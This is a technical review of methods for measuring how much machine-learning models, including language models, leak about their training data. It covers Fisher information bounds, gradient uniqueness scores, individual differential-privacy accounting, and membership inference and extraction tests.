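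For small convolutional networks, the guarantee lowered accuracy considerably. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a CIFAR-10 network that guaranteed a mean squared error of at least 0.1 for every training image reached 64% test accuracy, whereas ordinary networks exceed 90%. The method also requires a lot of computation. G_t has a row for every parameter and a column for every value in the record, and each entry is a second derivative, whereas gradient uniqueness needs only first derivatives. Guo and colleagues avoided storing the matrix and sampled only 50 pixels per step, but they still name the computation as an obstacle to using the method on larger models. They also note that the scores depend on the private data and can leak information about it, so an auditor should keep them secret.

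### Why prior knowledge defeats the bound

Noisy training doesn't remove the hardest assumption to justify, that the attacker's estimates are unbiased. Suppose the clinic treats students, whose ages average 20 with a standard deviation of 5. An attacker who ignores the published mean and guesses 20 will typically be off by 5 years, half the Cramér–Rao minimum for unbiased estimates. Hannun and colleagues write that when only one value is unknown, accepting some bias cannot lower the mean squared error. That is true only in the sense that no biased estimate is more accurate at every possible age, and an attacker who correctly assumes the patients are students needs accuracy only at the ages students are likely to be.

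The experiments by Guo and colleagues had the same problem. In one, every training image had a lower bound above 1 on the attacker's mean squared error, which they regarded as perfect privacy. But Bourne and Allison (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* that an attacker who has never seen the model can guess 0.5 for every pixel. Since pixels lie between 0 and 1, this guess has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so a lower bound above 0.25 cannot hold for all attackers.

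The gap is wider for text because text is discrete. If the attacker knows that the missing patient is either 20 or 70, they can make the same noisy estimate as before, with its standard deviation of 10 years, and choose the nearer age. They will be right 99.4% of the time, and their mean squared error will be about 16, compared with the bound of 100 for unbiased estimates.

One could instead compute FIL for the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, treating their values as continuous. Suppose the vectors of two surnames differ in 100 coordinates, each by half the standard deviation of the attacker's error. A single coordinate does little to distinguish the surnames, but if the errors are independent, an attacker who picks the surname whose vector is nearer to the estimate will be right 99.4% of the time, so a large minimum error per coordinate doesn't show that the name is safe.

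Anyone who knows the language can shorten the list of candidates. The sentence around a missing name may reveal the person's sex, nationality or profession, and some surnames are much more common than others. An address determines a landline number's area code. The first digits of a payment card number identify the issuer, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. An attacker can also use a second language model to rank the candidates. Using such information pulls the attacker's estimates towards likely values, which makes them biased. Randomly assigned digits are the hardest to guess this way, but the attacker still knows that each is one of ten.

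### Bounds that allow for prior knowledge

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, replaced the Cramér–Rao bound with the van Trees inequality, which covers biased attacks. They studied systems in which a user's device runs the first few layers of a network and sends the noisy result to a server, which might try to reconstruct the input. For any attack,

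average mean squared error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + P)

where P measures how strongly the distribution of the data already constrains each value. For the students, if their ages follow a Gaussian distribution, P is 1/25. FIL squared is 1/100, so the mean squared error is at least 20, or about 4.5 years. Guessing 20 gives 5 years, so in this case the published mean barely helps the attacker.

Both averages must run over the distribution of the data. For any particular record, there is an attack that outputs exactly that record without looking at anything, and it fails only on other records. An average over students does not protect an unusual patient of 70, so the bound lacks the guarantee for individual records that made FIL attractive.

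The bound also requires knowing P. Maeng and colleagues estimated it from samples after adding noise to the images to smooth their distribution. The bound held against their attacks when the smoothing was strong, but an attack violated it on CIFAR-10 when the smoothing was weak, and they recommend treating such estimates as a guideline. For natural language, P would have to capture most of what makes text predictable, and tokens are discrete, which violates the inequality's smoothness conditions.

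Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, tightened the bound by treating each direction in the data separately. Suppose a record has two values, with Fisher information of 100 about the first and 1 about the second. Ignoring the prior, the older formula gives a minimum average squared error of 2/101, or about 0.02. The new one averages 1/100 and 1/1, which gives about 0.5. The higher figure is correct, but it could mislead an auditor, because the attacker may still know the first value to within 0.1. In the same way, a document can have a high average error even when a phone number in it is exposed.

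Hwang and colleagues also derive a bound for systems without noise, but it is above zero only if the encoder consistently discards some directions in the input. An encoder that compresses an image plausibly does this. The bound seems less likely to help with a short secret in the training data of a model with billions of weights, because even a small change to the secret could change many of those weights.

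Instead of using Fisher information, Bourne and Allison limit the number of bits that private stochastic gradient descent reveals about a record. They combine this limit with an estimate of how unpredictable the data are to get a minimum average error for any attacker, even one who knows the data distribution and every other record. They tested this approach on images.

In *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022) bound the probability that an attacker guesses a discrete secret exactly. The bound accounts for the probability the attacker assigns to each candidate beforehand, and the amount of leakage it can tolerate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with noisy gradients on one sentence containing a "credit card number", a single token chosen at random from 50,256.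 They measured the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for the best guess without the model and 1 for certain success. At a privacy parameter of ε = 6, the bound on the advantage was close to 0.5, and the advantage of their attack was lower.

These bounds suit names and numbers better than FIL does, but they are less useful for finding memorized records. Bourne and Allison compute the leakage from the noise level and sampling rate alone, so it is the same for every record in the training set. The bound that Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi used for GPT-2 also depends on the training settings and the list of candidates, not on the particular token in the sentence. An auditor could use either bound to put an upper limit on what an attacker can learn, but not to rank records by how exposed they are.

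### How far FIL has reached into language models

DistilBERT, with about 66 million parameters, appears to be the largest language model to which anyone has applied an FIL bound. Maeng and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge the sentiment of film reviews and split it between a user's device and a server. The attacker estimated the vectors of the input tokens and matched each to the nearest vector in the vocabulary. The attacker consistently recovered fewer tokens when dFIL was lower. Setting 1/dFIL to 10 reduced accuracy on the sentiment task from the unmodified model's 91% to about 83%.

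This experiment used reviews that a user sends to a finished model, not reviews in its training data, so it provides little evidence about whether FIL can detect memorized text. The model is also more than a hundred times smaller than one with 8 billion parameters. More recent Fisher-based work doesn't address these limitations. Hwang and colleagues tested only images, as did *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025).

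Some newer papers on large language models use similar terms for other quantities. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) computes Fisher information for a model's internal states, which measures how changes in those states affect the next-token prediction, not how training data affect the weights. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves a limit on how many tokens of a user's prompt an attacker can recover from a model's internal activations, assuming that every token in the vocabulary is equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, with 50,000 tokens, an attacker who learned nothing about a token from the activations could guess it at most about 6% of the time. The assumption fails for real text, where an attacker who has recovered "the United States of" can guess the next word.

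## Can every training example of a language model be scored while it trains?

Computing Fisher information loss during training requires second derivatives and added noise, and researchers have only managed it for small models. Abdelghafar and colleagues designed gradient uniqueness (GNQ), which requires neither, to let a developer score every example during an ordinary training run without changing the run or planting test records in the data. On a small version of GPT-2, it made each training step about 11% slower. It is less clear what a high score means, because GNQ's theory concerns whether an example was in the training data, while most of the experiments tested whether someone could extract it.

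### How far one gradient stands out

At each training step, an example with gradient g gets the score gᵀS⁻¹g, where S combines the gradients of the other examples with the regularization constant λ. One can picture S as an ellipse around the origin that is wider in directions where the other gradients are longer. An example whose gradient ends on the ellipse scores 1, and one whose gradient is three times as long in the same direction scores 9.

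Abdelghafar and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to seven points. Six points pull the line counter-clockwise, while the seventh pulls it clockwise and gets by far the highest score. Three points have a smaller prediction error than the seventh and three have a larger one, so no loss cut-off could separate it from the rest.

The seventh point scores high because its gradient is long in a direction where the other gradients are short. The clockwise pull does not explain the score by itself. Replacing g with −g leaves gᵀS⁻¹g unchanged, so an example that pulled directly against all the others would score as low as one that pulled with them.

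### Avoiding a matrix the size of the model

The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so S would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take up roughly 60 petabytes. A direct calculation would also need a different S for every example, since each example is left out of its own comparison.

The algorithm by Abdelghafar and colleagues compares each example only with the others in its batch. If the batch has B examples, let G be the matrix with one gradient per row, and let K = GGᵀ. K is a B × B table of the dot products between gradients. The calculation then relies on the push-through identity:

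(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹Gᵀ = Gᵀ(GGᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The two sides are equal because multiplying each on the left by GᵀG + λI and on the right by GGᵀ + λI gives GᵀGGᵀ + λGᵀ. The inverse on the left has one row per parameter, while the inverse on the right has only one row per example. The jth diagonal entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹, which we call hⱼ, is therefore the score that example j would get if S included its own gradient.

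To take that gradient out again, the algorithm uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which shows how an inverse changes when one adds a single outer product to a matrix. The result is

GNQⱼ = hⱼ / (1 − hⱼ)

In the two-weight model, the odd example had a score of 25/26 with its own gradient included. The formula converts this score to 25, which matches the direct calculation.

The algorithm also avoids storing the gradients. For one input to a linear layer, the gradient is the outer product of the layer's input x and the error signal δ that backpropagation sends to the layer. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore (xⱼ·xₖ)(δⱼ·δₖ). Training already computes these vectors, and K is the sum of the products over the layers. Abdelghafar and colleagues call these tables of products ghost kernels.

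On a network with 4,450 parameters, the direct calculation took 5.47 seconds per batch and the fast one took 0.04 seconds. Their scores differed by at most two parts in ten billion. On GPT-2, a training step took 0.53 seconds without scoring and 0.59 seconds with it.

The GPT-2 batches had only 16 sequences of 128 tokens each. The ghost kernels need a product for every pair of token positions in the batch, so a batch of a million tokens would have about 490 times as many tokens but need about 240,000 times as many products. The 11% overhead therefore can't be assumed to hold for pretraining a large model. A developer could compare examples in smaller groups, which weakens the comparison, or store the gradients of one layer at a time, which takes a lot of memory.

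Small batches also change what the score measures. The 15 other gradients in the batch can cover at most 15 of 124 million directions, and in every other direction S contains only λ. Unless the batch includes similar texts, the score is therefore close to the squared gradient norm divided by λ and is a poor measure of uniqueness.

### A bound that can exceed its own maximum

The theory starts from a pool of candidate examples, each with some chance of being in the training set. Let T be 1 if a particular example was included and 0 if not. The mutual information between T and the finished model measures, in bits, how much the model reveals about T. If the mutual information is close to zero, no attacker can guess T much better than someone who has not seen the model.

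Training data affect the model only through the batch gradients, so Abdelghafar and colleagues can limit the total by a sum over training steps:

I(T; final model) ≤ Σₜ I(T; ĝₜ | θₜ)

Here ĝₜ is the average gradient of the batch at step t, and θₜ stands for the parameters just before that step. If the batch gradient follows a Gaussian distribution, each term has a simple formula. When half of the candidates are in the training set and each batch is a small part of it, the formula comes to approximately

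½ log₂(1 + GNQₜ) − ¼ log₂(1 + 2 GNQₜ)

The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, so a bound above one bit doesn't limit what an attacker can learn about the answer. The bound for a single step exceeds one bit once the score exceeds about 30. Abdelghafar and colleagues plotted the scores of 20 randomly chosen news articles during training, and the articles' average scores ranged from 543 to 12,973. For these two averages, the formula gives bounds of 2.0 and 3.2 bits for one step, so it allows an attacker to be certain about every one of the 20 articles.

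Comparing an example with the whole pool instead of its batch would lower its score, perhaps enough to make the bound informative. But the bound includes every training step, while the fast algorithm scores an example only at steps when it is in the batch. A score of just 0.1 at every step would reach one bit after about 330 steps.

Adding up an example's scores doesn't give the right ranking either, because an example with a lower total can have a higher bound. A total of 100 corresponds to 1.4 bits if it comes from a single step, but to about 10 bits if it comes from a hundred steps with a score of 1 each.

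The Gaussian assumption is a more basic problem. Abdelghafar and colleagues defend it partly because, for a given covariance, the Gaussian distribution has the highest possible entropy (a measure of uncertainty). That would make the assumption cautious if the bound only added entropies, but the bound subtracts the entropies of the batch gradient when T is known from its entropy when T is unknown. Overestimating the subtracted entropies makes the bound too low, so the result is an approximation, not a proven limit on what an attacker can learn.

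### Which sentences the model repeats

GNQ may still be a useful ranking, and in the experiments it often was. Abdelghafar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 400 sentences. Half stated well-known facts, such as the freezing point of water, and the rest made surprising false claims, such as that spaghetti grows on vines in underwater caves. The false sentences tended to score higher.

The researchers then gave the model the first 12 tokens of a sentence and counted the sentence as extracted if the model completed the rest exactly. They ranked the sentences by their highest GNQ during training and separately by counterfactual memorization.

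| Sentences tested | Extracted, ranked by GNQ | Extracted, ranked by counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Top 40 | 35 | 19 |
| Top 80 | 64 | 41 |

The 20 sentences with the highest counterfactual memorization were no easier to extract than random ones. In two random draws of 20 sentences, the model completed 5 in one and 9 in the other.

GNQ succeeds partly by separating false sentences from true ones, since the false ones were easier to extract, but this can't be the whole explanation. Of the 14 sentences extracted in the random draws, 11 were false. If about half of the 40 sentences drawn were false, the model could complete roughly 55% of the false ones. A ranking that only put false sentences first would then have found about 11 extractable sentences in its top 20, whereas GNQ found 20.

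Sentence length might explain some of the rest. An attacker who has the first 12 tokens of a short sentence has few left to complete, and averaging the loss over fewer tokens tends to produce a larger gradient norm. The experiment also didn't include a ranking by gradient norm alone at the same training steps, so it isn't clear whether measuring uniqueness added anything to measuring the norm, especially if the batches were small.

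The well-known facts are meant to score low. GPT-2 had already learned most of them, so fine-tuning on them changed little. But the model may still recite them, so a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge that many documents teach.

For a second test, Abdelghafar and colleagues used a GPT-2 model that someone else had trained from scratch for 100 epochs on AG-News, a collection of short news articles. They scored a random sample of the articles at 11 saved checkpoints and added up each article's scores. An article counted as extracted if the final model, given the article's first 45 tokens, got at least 98% of the remaining tokens right. Articles with higher total scores were generally more likely to be extracted, but only 70% of the highest-scoring group were, compared with nearly 90% of the next group.

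Abdelghafar and colleagues suggest that a weak attack may fail to use information that the model holds. Another possible explanation is that the highest-scoring group includes articles the model had not yet learned, since a long gradient late in training means that the model still predicts the article badly. In that case, a better attack would not help much. Comparing the losses of the two groups could test this.

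Other signs of memorization also predict extraction poorly. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on texts containing email addresses and phone numbers. They checked whether scores from the finished models predicted which of these an attacker would extract. The loss had an AUC of 0.69 and a recent membership attack 0.54, which is barely better than guessing. In separate runs, the same membership attack distinguished training records from other records with an AUC above 0.96 for several models.

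### When copies are spread over many batches

Repetition is one of the main causes of extraction, and GNQ handles it awkwardly. Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, on the same 50 records, repeating them a different number of times in each test. The model revealed none of the records when each appeared once, 36% at five times, 90% at ten and 98% at fifty.

GNQ's full definition compares an example with the whole dataset. If a record appeared fifty times, each copy would score less than 1/49, because S would contain the same gradient 49 times. The score would therefore be lowest for the records that are easiest to extract, as is counterfactual memorization of a single copy.

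The fast algorithm has the opposite problem. Noor and colleagues used about 83,000 examples per epoch in batches of 64, so each copy of a record that appears fifty times would have no other copy in its batch about 96% of the time, and would then look unique. This error is the more useful one for someone worried about extraction, but it also affects harmless text. In the two-weight model, an ordinary example labelled 2 scores 0.02 at the start of training when compared with the whole dataset, but 4 in a batch where all the other ordinary examples are labelled 0.

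The score also depends on which examples happen to share a batch. The odd example from that model scores 25 in a batch with no copy of itself, but 0.96 in a batch with one copy. An auditor could reduce this problem by finding duplicates first and scoring each group of copies as one record. Exact copies are easy to find, but the same phone number in differently worded documents is harder to find.

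### During training or afterwards

The AG-News test computed GNQ from 11 checkpoints saved over 100 epochs instead of during training, so it missed almost everything that happened between checkpoints. An auditor who receives only the finished model can't compute GNQ.

An auditor with a finished model and its training data can still compute a score closely related to GNQ. Dorseuil and colleagues tested an influence-function estimate, gᵀH⁻¹g, where H contains the second derivatives of the total loss. GNQ has the same form but replaces H with S, which is built from gradients and is the empirical Fisher of the other examples, apart from the λ term and any averaging. Dorseuil and colleagues use only the last layer, which makes the calculation 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the 200 reference models of a strong membership attack. In the two settings where they tried the whole network,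 the calculation was slower and found fewer of the exposed examples.

Their Newton-step variant found more of the most exposed examples than the gradient norm did in all eight of their settings, and more than the loss did in seven. The difference was largest for a network that predicts California house prices, where the Newton-step estimate found 75% of these examples and the gradient norm found 23%. For linear regression, they prove that an example's expected vulnerability depends, to a first approximation, on the product of how unusual its input is and the squared distance of its label from the true trend, so neither factor is enough by itself.

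Because these estimates use gradients from the end of training, they can miss examples that the model has fitted almost perfectly. Scoring during training detects such examples while the model is still learning them. However, the developer must decide before training to compute the scores, and an outsider has to trust the developer's records.

Dorseuil and colleagues warn that deleting the highest-scoring examples and training again often exposes other examples that had seemed safe, so the new run would need its own scores.

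### What noise adds

Per-example scores can come with a guarantee if the developer adds noise during training. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) describes how to track the privacy loss over all steps of private stochastic gradient descent. The usual calculation assumes that every example's gradient has the maximum permitted length, C, at every step, so all examples get the same privacy-loss bound, ε. Many examples have much shorter gradients and therefore reveal less.

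*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) replaces the clipping threshold C with each example's own gradient norm. An example in the batch shifts the noisy sum by its gradient g. For a given noise level and sampling rate, the length of g determines how easily an attacker could notice the shift. Adding up the privacy loss from each step gives each example its own ε.

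Scoring each example during training takes little computation. Yu and colleagues found that updating the gradient norms only once every two epochs gave estimates whose correlation with the exact values was above 0.99. Rounding the norms to the nearest hundredth of C cut the calculation time for CIFAR-10 from more than seven hours to less than three seconds. The resulting values of ε ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, with about 35% of the images at the maximum. Images with a higher final loss generally had a higher ε.

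However, the guarantee is weaker than it looks from the numbers. It applies to the sequence of intermediate models from the actual run, as if that sequence had been fixed in advance, but the example itself influences which models occur. Taken literally, the definition guarantees even less. It allows a small probability δ of failure, and any exact sequence of models has a probability far below δ, so the condition holds for every ε, including zero.

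*Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem by treating the intermediate models as random. Thudi and colleagues compare the distribution of training runs on a dataset with the distribution on the same dataset plus one example. Their theorem bounds the difference between these distributions by an average of the privacy losses over possible runs that gives more weight to runs with high losses. To estimate that average, they trained ten models. The calculation for each example needs only that example and the saved checkpoints.

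For some examples, the resulting ε was less than a tenth of the standard one. Correctly classified images were better protected on average than misclassified ones. In the first few steps of training, though, the new analysis gave higher privacy losses than the standard one. Thudi et al. and Yu et al. tested their methods only on image classifiers.

A small ε of this kind limits every possible membership attack on the released model, which a low GNQ does not. It also limits counterfactual memorization, and Thudi and colleagues note that an example with a small ε would not need unlearning. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution of the gradients, because the developer adds the Gaussian noise and knows its size. The only uncertainty comes from estimating the average from a limited number of runs.

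However, the limit is useful only if it is tight. If the ε values that Yu and colleagues report were full guarantees, an ε of 1.0 would cap Feldman's memorization score at 0.63, but an ε of 7.8 would hardly limit it. Also, with the usual way of summing gradients, ε depends only on the length of an example's gradient, not on how many other examples have gradients in the same direction.

*Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) instead gives every example the same privacy budget, uses those gradient norms to track how much of it is left, and stops training on an example when its budget runs out. This gives a standard guarantee for the whole dataset, but an auditor can no longer see which examples are more exposed.

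VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, is one of the few large language models trained with noise from the start. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) explains that VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, which its developers made by splitting and merging documents. The guarantee does not cover data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the model without noise, it revealed 46% of the records that occurred fifty times.

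They also fine-tuned all four models with noise, at ε = 5, and extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts. Some models became much less accurate. LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%. The formal guarantee does not explain why the attacks failed on the most repeated records, because fifty copies of a record weaken it to a factor of e²⁵⁰, which is too large to be meaningful.

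## Can gradients and curvature show, after training, that a text was in the training data?

Scoring examples during training requires the developer's cooperation. Someone who has only the finished model, such as a patient who suspects that a company trained on their medical letter, needs a membership test. The simplest one flags a text if the model's loss on it is low. With access to the weights, a tester can also compute gradients and curvature, but researchers disagree about how much these can improve on a test that uses only the loss. Researchers have reported very high success rates for gradient tests on language models, mostly in experiments where the training texts also differed in content from the texts left out of training.

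### Is the loss enough?

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under certain conditions the best possible membership test needs only the loss. Their premise concerns the randomness of training. They assume that the probability of ending up with parameters θ is

P(θ | training data) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training examples and the temperature T sets how random training is. If this holds, adding an example z to the data multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−ℓ(θ; z)/T), up to a constant. Everything else about θ cancels when one compares the probabilities with and without z. The logarithm of their ratio is

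(τ(z) − ℓ(θ; z)) / T

where τ(z) is roughly the loss on z that is typical of models trained without it.

The threshold τ(z) varies by example. A model that has never seen a particular string of ten random digits has a loss of about 23 on it, while its loss on an unseen sentence placing Paris in France might be 3. A loss of 10 is therefore strong evidence that the digits were in the training data, but evidence that the sentence was not. Many loss-only tests use one threshold for all texts, so their failures don't contradict the theorem.

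Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the premise. Under the formula above, the final parameters would vary a lot in directions where the loss is flat and little where it is steep. But ordinary training takes steps of finite size on random batches, and the batch gradients are noisier in the steep directions. In Suri and colleagues' approximation, this extra noise roughly offsets the effect of the steepness when the steps are small, so the parameters vary about equally in all directions. The probability of θ then depends on its distance from the minimum, which the loss alone doesn't determine.

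Their test estimates where the minimum would be with the record and where it would be without it, and checks which of the two is closer to the actual weights. If g is the record's gradient, n the number of training records, G the sum of the other records' gradients divided by n, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, the main part of the score is

−‖H⁻¹g‖²/n − 2 (H⁻¹G)·(H⁻¹g)

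If the record was in the training data and training reached the minimum, its gradient cancels those of the other records, so G = −g/n and the score is ‖H⁻¹g‖²/n. If the record was not in the data, G is zero and the score is −‖H⁻¹g‖²/n. The length of H⁻¹g is the same in both cases, so length alone cannot show membership. In one experiment, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first term alone identified 1% of the training records, no better than guessing. The second identified 2.6%, and the two together identified 17.6%.

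This also explains why gᵀH⁻¹g did no better than chance as a membership test for Suri and colleagues, even though Dorseuil and colleagues successfully used it to find the most exposed training examples. The score can rank records that are known to be in the training data, but a high value doesn't show that a record was there.

Suri and colleagues compared their test with a single loss threshold and with LiRA, the attack that Hayes and colleagues later ran on language models. LiRA's reference models in effect give each record its own threshold. The table gives the share of training records that each method correctly identified at a false-positive rate of 1%.

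| Model and data | Loss threshold | LiRA | Inverse-Hessian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, shopping records | 1.0% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Two-layer network, clothing images | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Logistic model, odd or even digits | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The inverse-Hessian test needs no reference models, but the tester must know every other record in the training data, and the test performs far worse without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues checked whether this knowledge explained the test's whole advantage by giving it to a loss-based attack with 100 reference models per record. That attack had an AUC of 0.74, against 0.79 for theirs, so using the parameters does seem to help. But LiRA did slightly better on the digit model, which fits the theory's assumptions best.

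The derivation also assumes that removing the record leaves H unchanged, which Suri and colleagues expect to hold unless the record is an outlier. In the two-weight model, removing the odd example lowers the total second derivative for w₂ from 1 to 0. That example's gradient is zero at the fitted weights, so both terms of the score are zero. The test is therefore least reliable for memorized outliers, which are often the records that matter most for privacy.

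Even if the premise of Sablayrolles and colleagues were true, gradients could still help estimate τ(z). They tried a variant that checks whether the weights have moved in the direction that training on z would push them. In a logistic regression experiment with 400 images, it was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold. They warn that it doesn't suit neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

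So the 2019 theorem doesn't show that gradients are useless for models trained in the ordinary way. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites it as a reason to study only tests that use a model's outputs. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much better the best test with access to the weights could be than the best test without it.

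### Curvature as a cheap substitute for retraining

A tester can estimate input loss curvature from one trained model. The usual method adds a tiny random amount to every pixel of an image, measures how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels changes, and averages the squared change over about ten repetitions. Garg and colleagues found that the resulting scores resemble counterfactual memorization scores, which require thousands of trained models. Ravikumar and colleagues estimate that computing curvature takes roughly 1,000 times less computation.

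They also derived three bounds to explain the resemblance. The first limits an example's memorization score, as Feldman defines it:

memorization ≤ (average curvature at the example) / L + c

The average is over models trained without the example, and L is the largest possible loss. The offset c is a sum of several terms, most of which grow with the number of training examples, m. One is about 4mγ/L, where γ is a limit on the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. With 50,000 examples and a gap of 1% of L, this term alone is about 2,000. Since no memorization score can exceed 1, the bound then gives no information about any image. For this term to fall below 1, the gap would have to be less than five millionths of L.

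Under ε-differential privacy, the second bound limits only the average curvature over the data. Its main term is L(m + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)), which is about 32,000 times L for m = 50,000 examples and ε = 1. The third bound, given earlier, caps memorization at 1 − e^(−ε) and doesn't involve curvature.

The experiments are better evidence for the link than the bounds are. Ravikumar and colleagues sorted images into 50 groups by memorization score and plotted each group's average score against its highest curvature. The relationship was close to linear on two image datasets. But they fitted the slope and offset to the data, so the plots don't test the constants in the bound. The highest curvature in a group can also be very different from the curvature of a typical image in it.

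A later paper from the same group, *Curvature Clues* (2024), uses input loss curvature as a membership test for image classifiers. Late in training, curvature tends to be lower at training images than at other images, so low curvature suggests membership. Among the training images, however, high curvature suggests memorization. An image with high curvature could therefore be a memorized training image or one that was not in the training data.

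For text, a slightly changed token vector usually corresponds to no token. The scale of these vectors is also arbitrary. If a model multiplies them by a weight matrix, doubling the vectors and halving the weights leaves its predictions unchanged but divides the curvature by four. When a secret is at the end of a text, the vector of its last token affects only the predictions after it, so the curvature with respect to that vector is zero however well the model has memorized the token. A tester would have to change the preceding words instead.

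Replacing a few words in a text and measuring how much the loss rises is a rough discrete counterpart to measuring input loss curvature, because for small random changes to a continuous input, the average rise in the loss is proportional to the trace of the curvature. Researchers have used word-replacement tests on language models, but nobody seems to have published a membership test for text based on input loss curvature.

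### How dates and topics create false success

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests of whether a text was in the training data of Pythia models, which were trained on a public dataset, the Pile. The tests, including one based on replacing words in the text, mostly performed poorly. This may be because large models are often trained on each text only once, and because texts outside the training data may share many phrases with it.

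Other researchers had reported AUCs of around 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that those experiments treated texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and newer texts as non-members. A program that searches for mentions of recent years could separate these groups without access to the model. The model's loss and gradients also differ between the groups, because newer texts mention people and events that the model could not have learned about. That difference would exist even if none of the older texts had been in the training data.

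Filtering can have the same effect. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes how MIMIR, Duan and colleagues' benchmark, limits the overlap between non-members and the training data. In one version, at most 20% of a non-member's seven-token sequences may occur in a training text. A stricter limit makes the task easier, because the remaining non-members are less like the training data. Experimenters can avoid such errors by drawing all the texts from one pool and choosing at random which ones to train on. Membership tests of unlearned models need the same precaution.

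### What gradients add for language models

*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a text's gradient without updating the model. It summarizes the gradient's size, the location of its largest entries and how concentrated it is, then trains a small classifier on these features using texts already known to be in or out of the training data. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) updates the model once to raise its loss on a text, and gives a classifier measurements of the model's internal state and output from before and after the update. The table compares both tests with perplexity, a score based only on the average loss per token.

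| Experiment | AUC with gradients | AUC with perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues: LLaMA-7B, Wikipedia texts split by date | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues: five models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters, web pages from MIMIR | 0.57–0.59 | 0.52–0.57 |
| Ranjan and colleagues: three fine-tuned models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, questions and answers | 0.90–1.00 | 0.50–0.62 |

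At a false-positive rate of 5%, the gradient test identified 84% of the training texts in the first experiment, compared with 14% for perplexity. That false-positive rate would still be too high for searching large collections. If 100 of 100,000 candidate texts had been in the training data, the test would flag 84 of them, along with about 5,000 texts that had not.

The results on web pages are probably a better guide to what gradients add, and the gain there was small. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on Wikipedia texts and applied it to scientific papers, or the reverse, its AUC was only 0.66 to 0.68. A classifier that detected membership itself should transfer better between the two kinds of text.

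Another of their results suggests that the classifier can succeed without detecting membership. MIMIR labels texts by whether they were in the Pile, but Meta's published list of LLaMA's training sources doesn't include the Pile's collection of mathematics exercises. The classifier still separated the "members" of that collection from the "non-members" on LLaMA-7B with an AUC of 0.95, probably because it had learned some difference between the two sets of exercises.

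Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the members, so the member labels are reliable. But the non-members were questions about later events or questions with wrong answers, so a classifier could succeed by telling true answers from false ones. Oddly, perplexity also did little better than chance on texts the models had just been trained to memorize. Noor and colleagues' membership attack on fine-tuned models, which also used token probabilities, was far more successful.

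High success rates don't require gradients either. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports identifying 42% of training texts at a 5% false-positive rate in commercial models, using only the models' outputs. Outsiders rarely know exactly what such a model was trained on, so it is hard to ensure that the texts labeled members and non-members differ only in membership.

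LiRA provides a more reliable benchmark, since Hayes and colleagues chose the training texts at random. With 128 reference models, its AUC was 0.70 for a model with 85 million parameters but only 0.55 for one with a billion. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass over the data to 0.80 after ten. If the premise of Sablayrolles and colleagues holds for these models, no gradient test could do much better than a well-calibrated attack of this kind. Otherwise, a gradient test might do better, but neither Zhang, Wang and colleagues nor Ranjan and colleagues compared their tests with LiRA.

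No one has shown that the inverse-Hessian test works at this scale either. Approximations avoid storing the Hessian, but they took 85 seconds per record on a network with only about 20,000 weights.

The choice of text can matter more than the choice of measure. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) planted test records that each ended in a token chosen to be very unlikely. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, they identified 49.6% of these records at a false-positive rate of 1%, using only the loss. With random tokens, as in earlier work, they identified 4.2%. They drew members and non-members from the same source, so differences in content cannot explain the result. However, the result shows how well a model can retain records designed to stand out, not ordinary ones.

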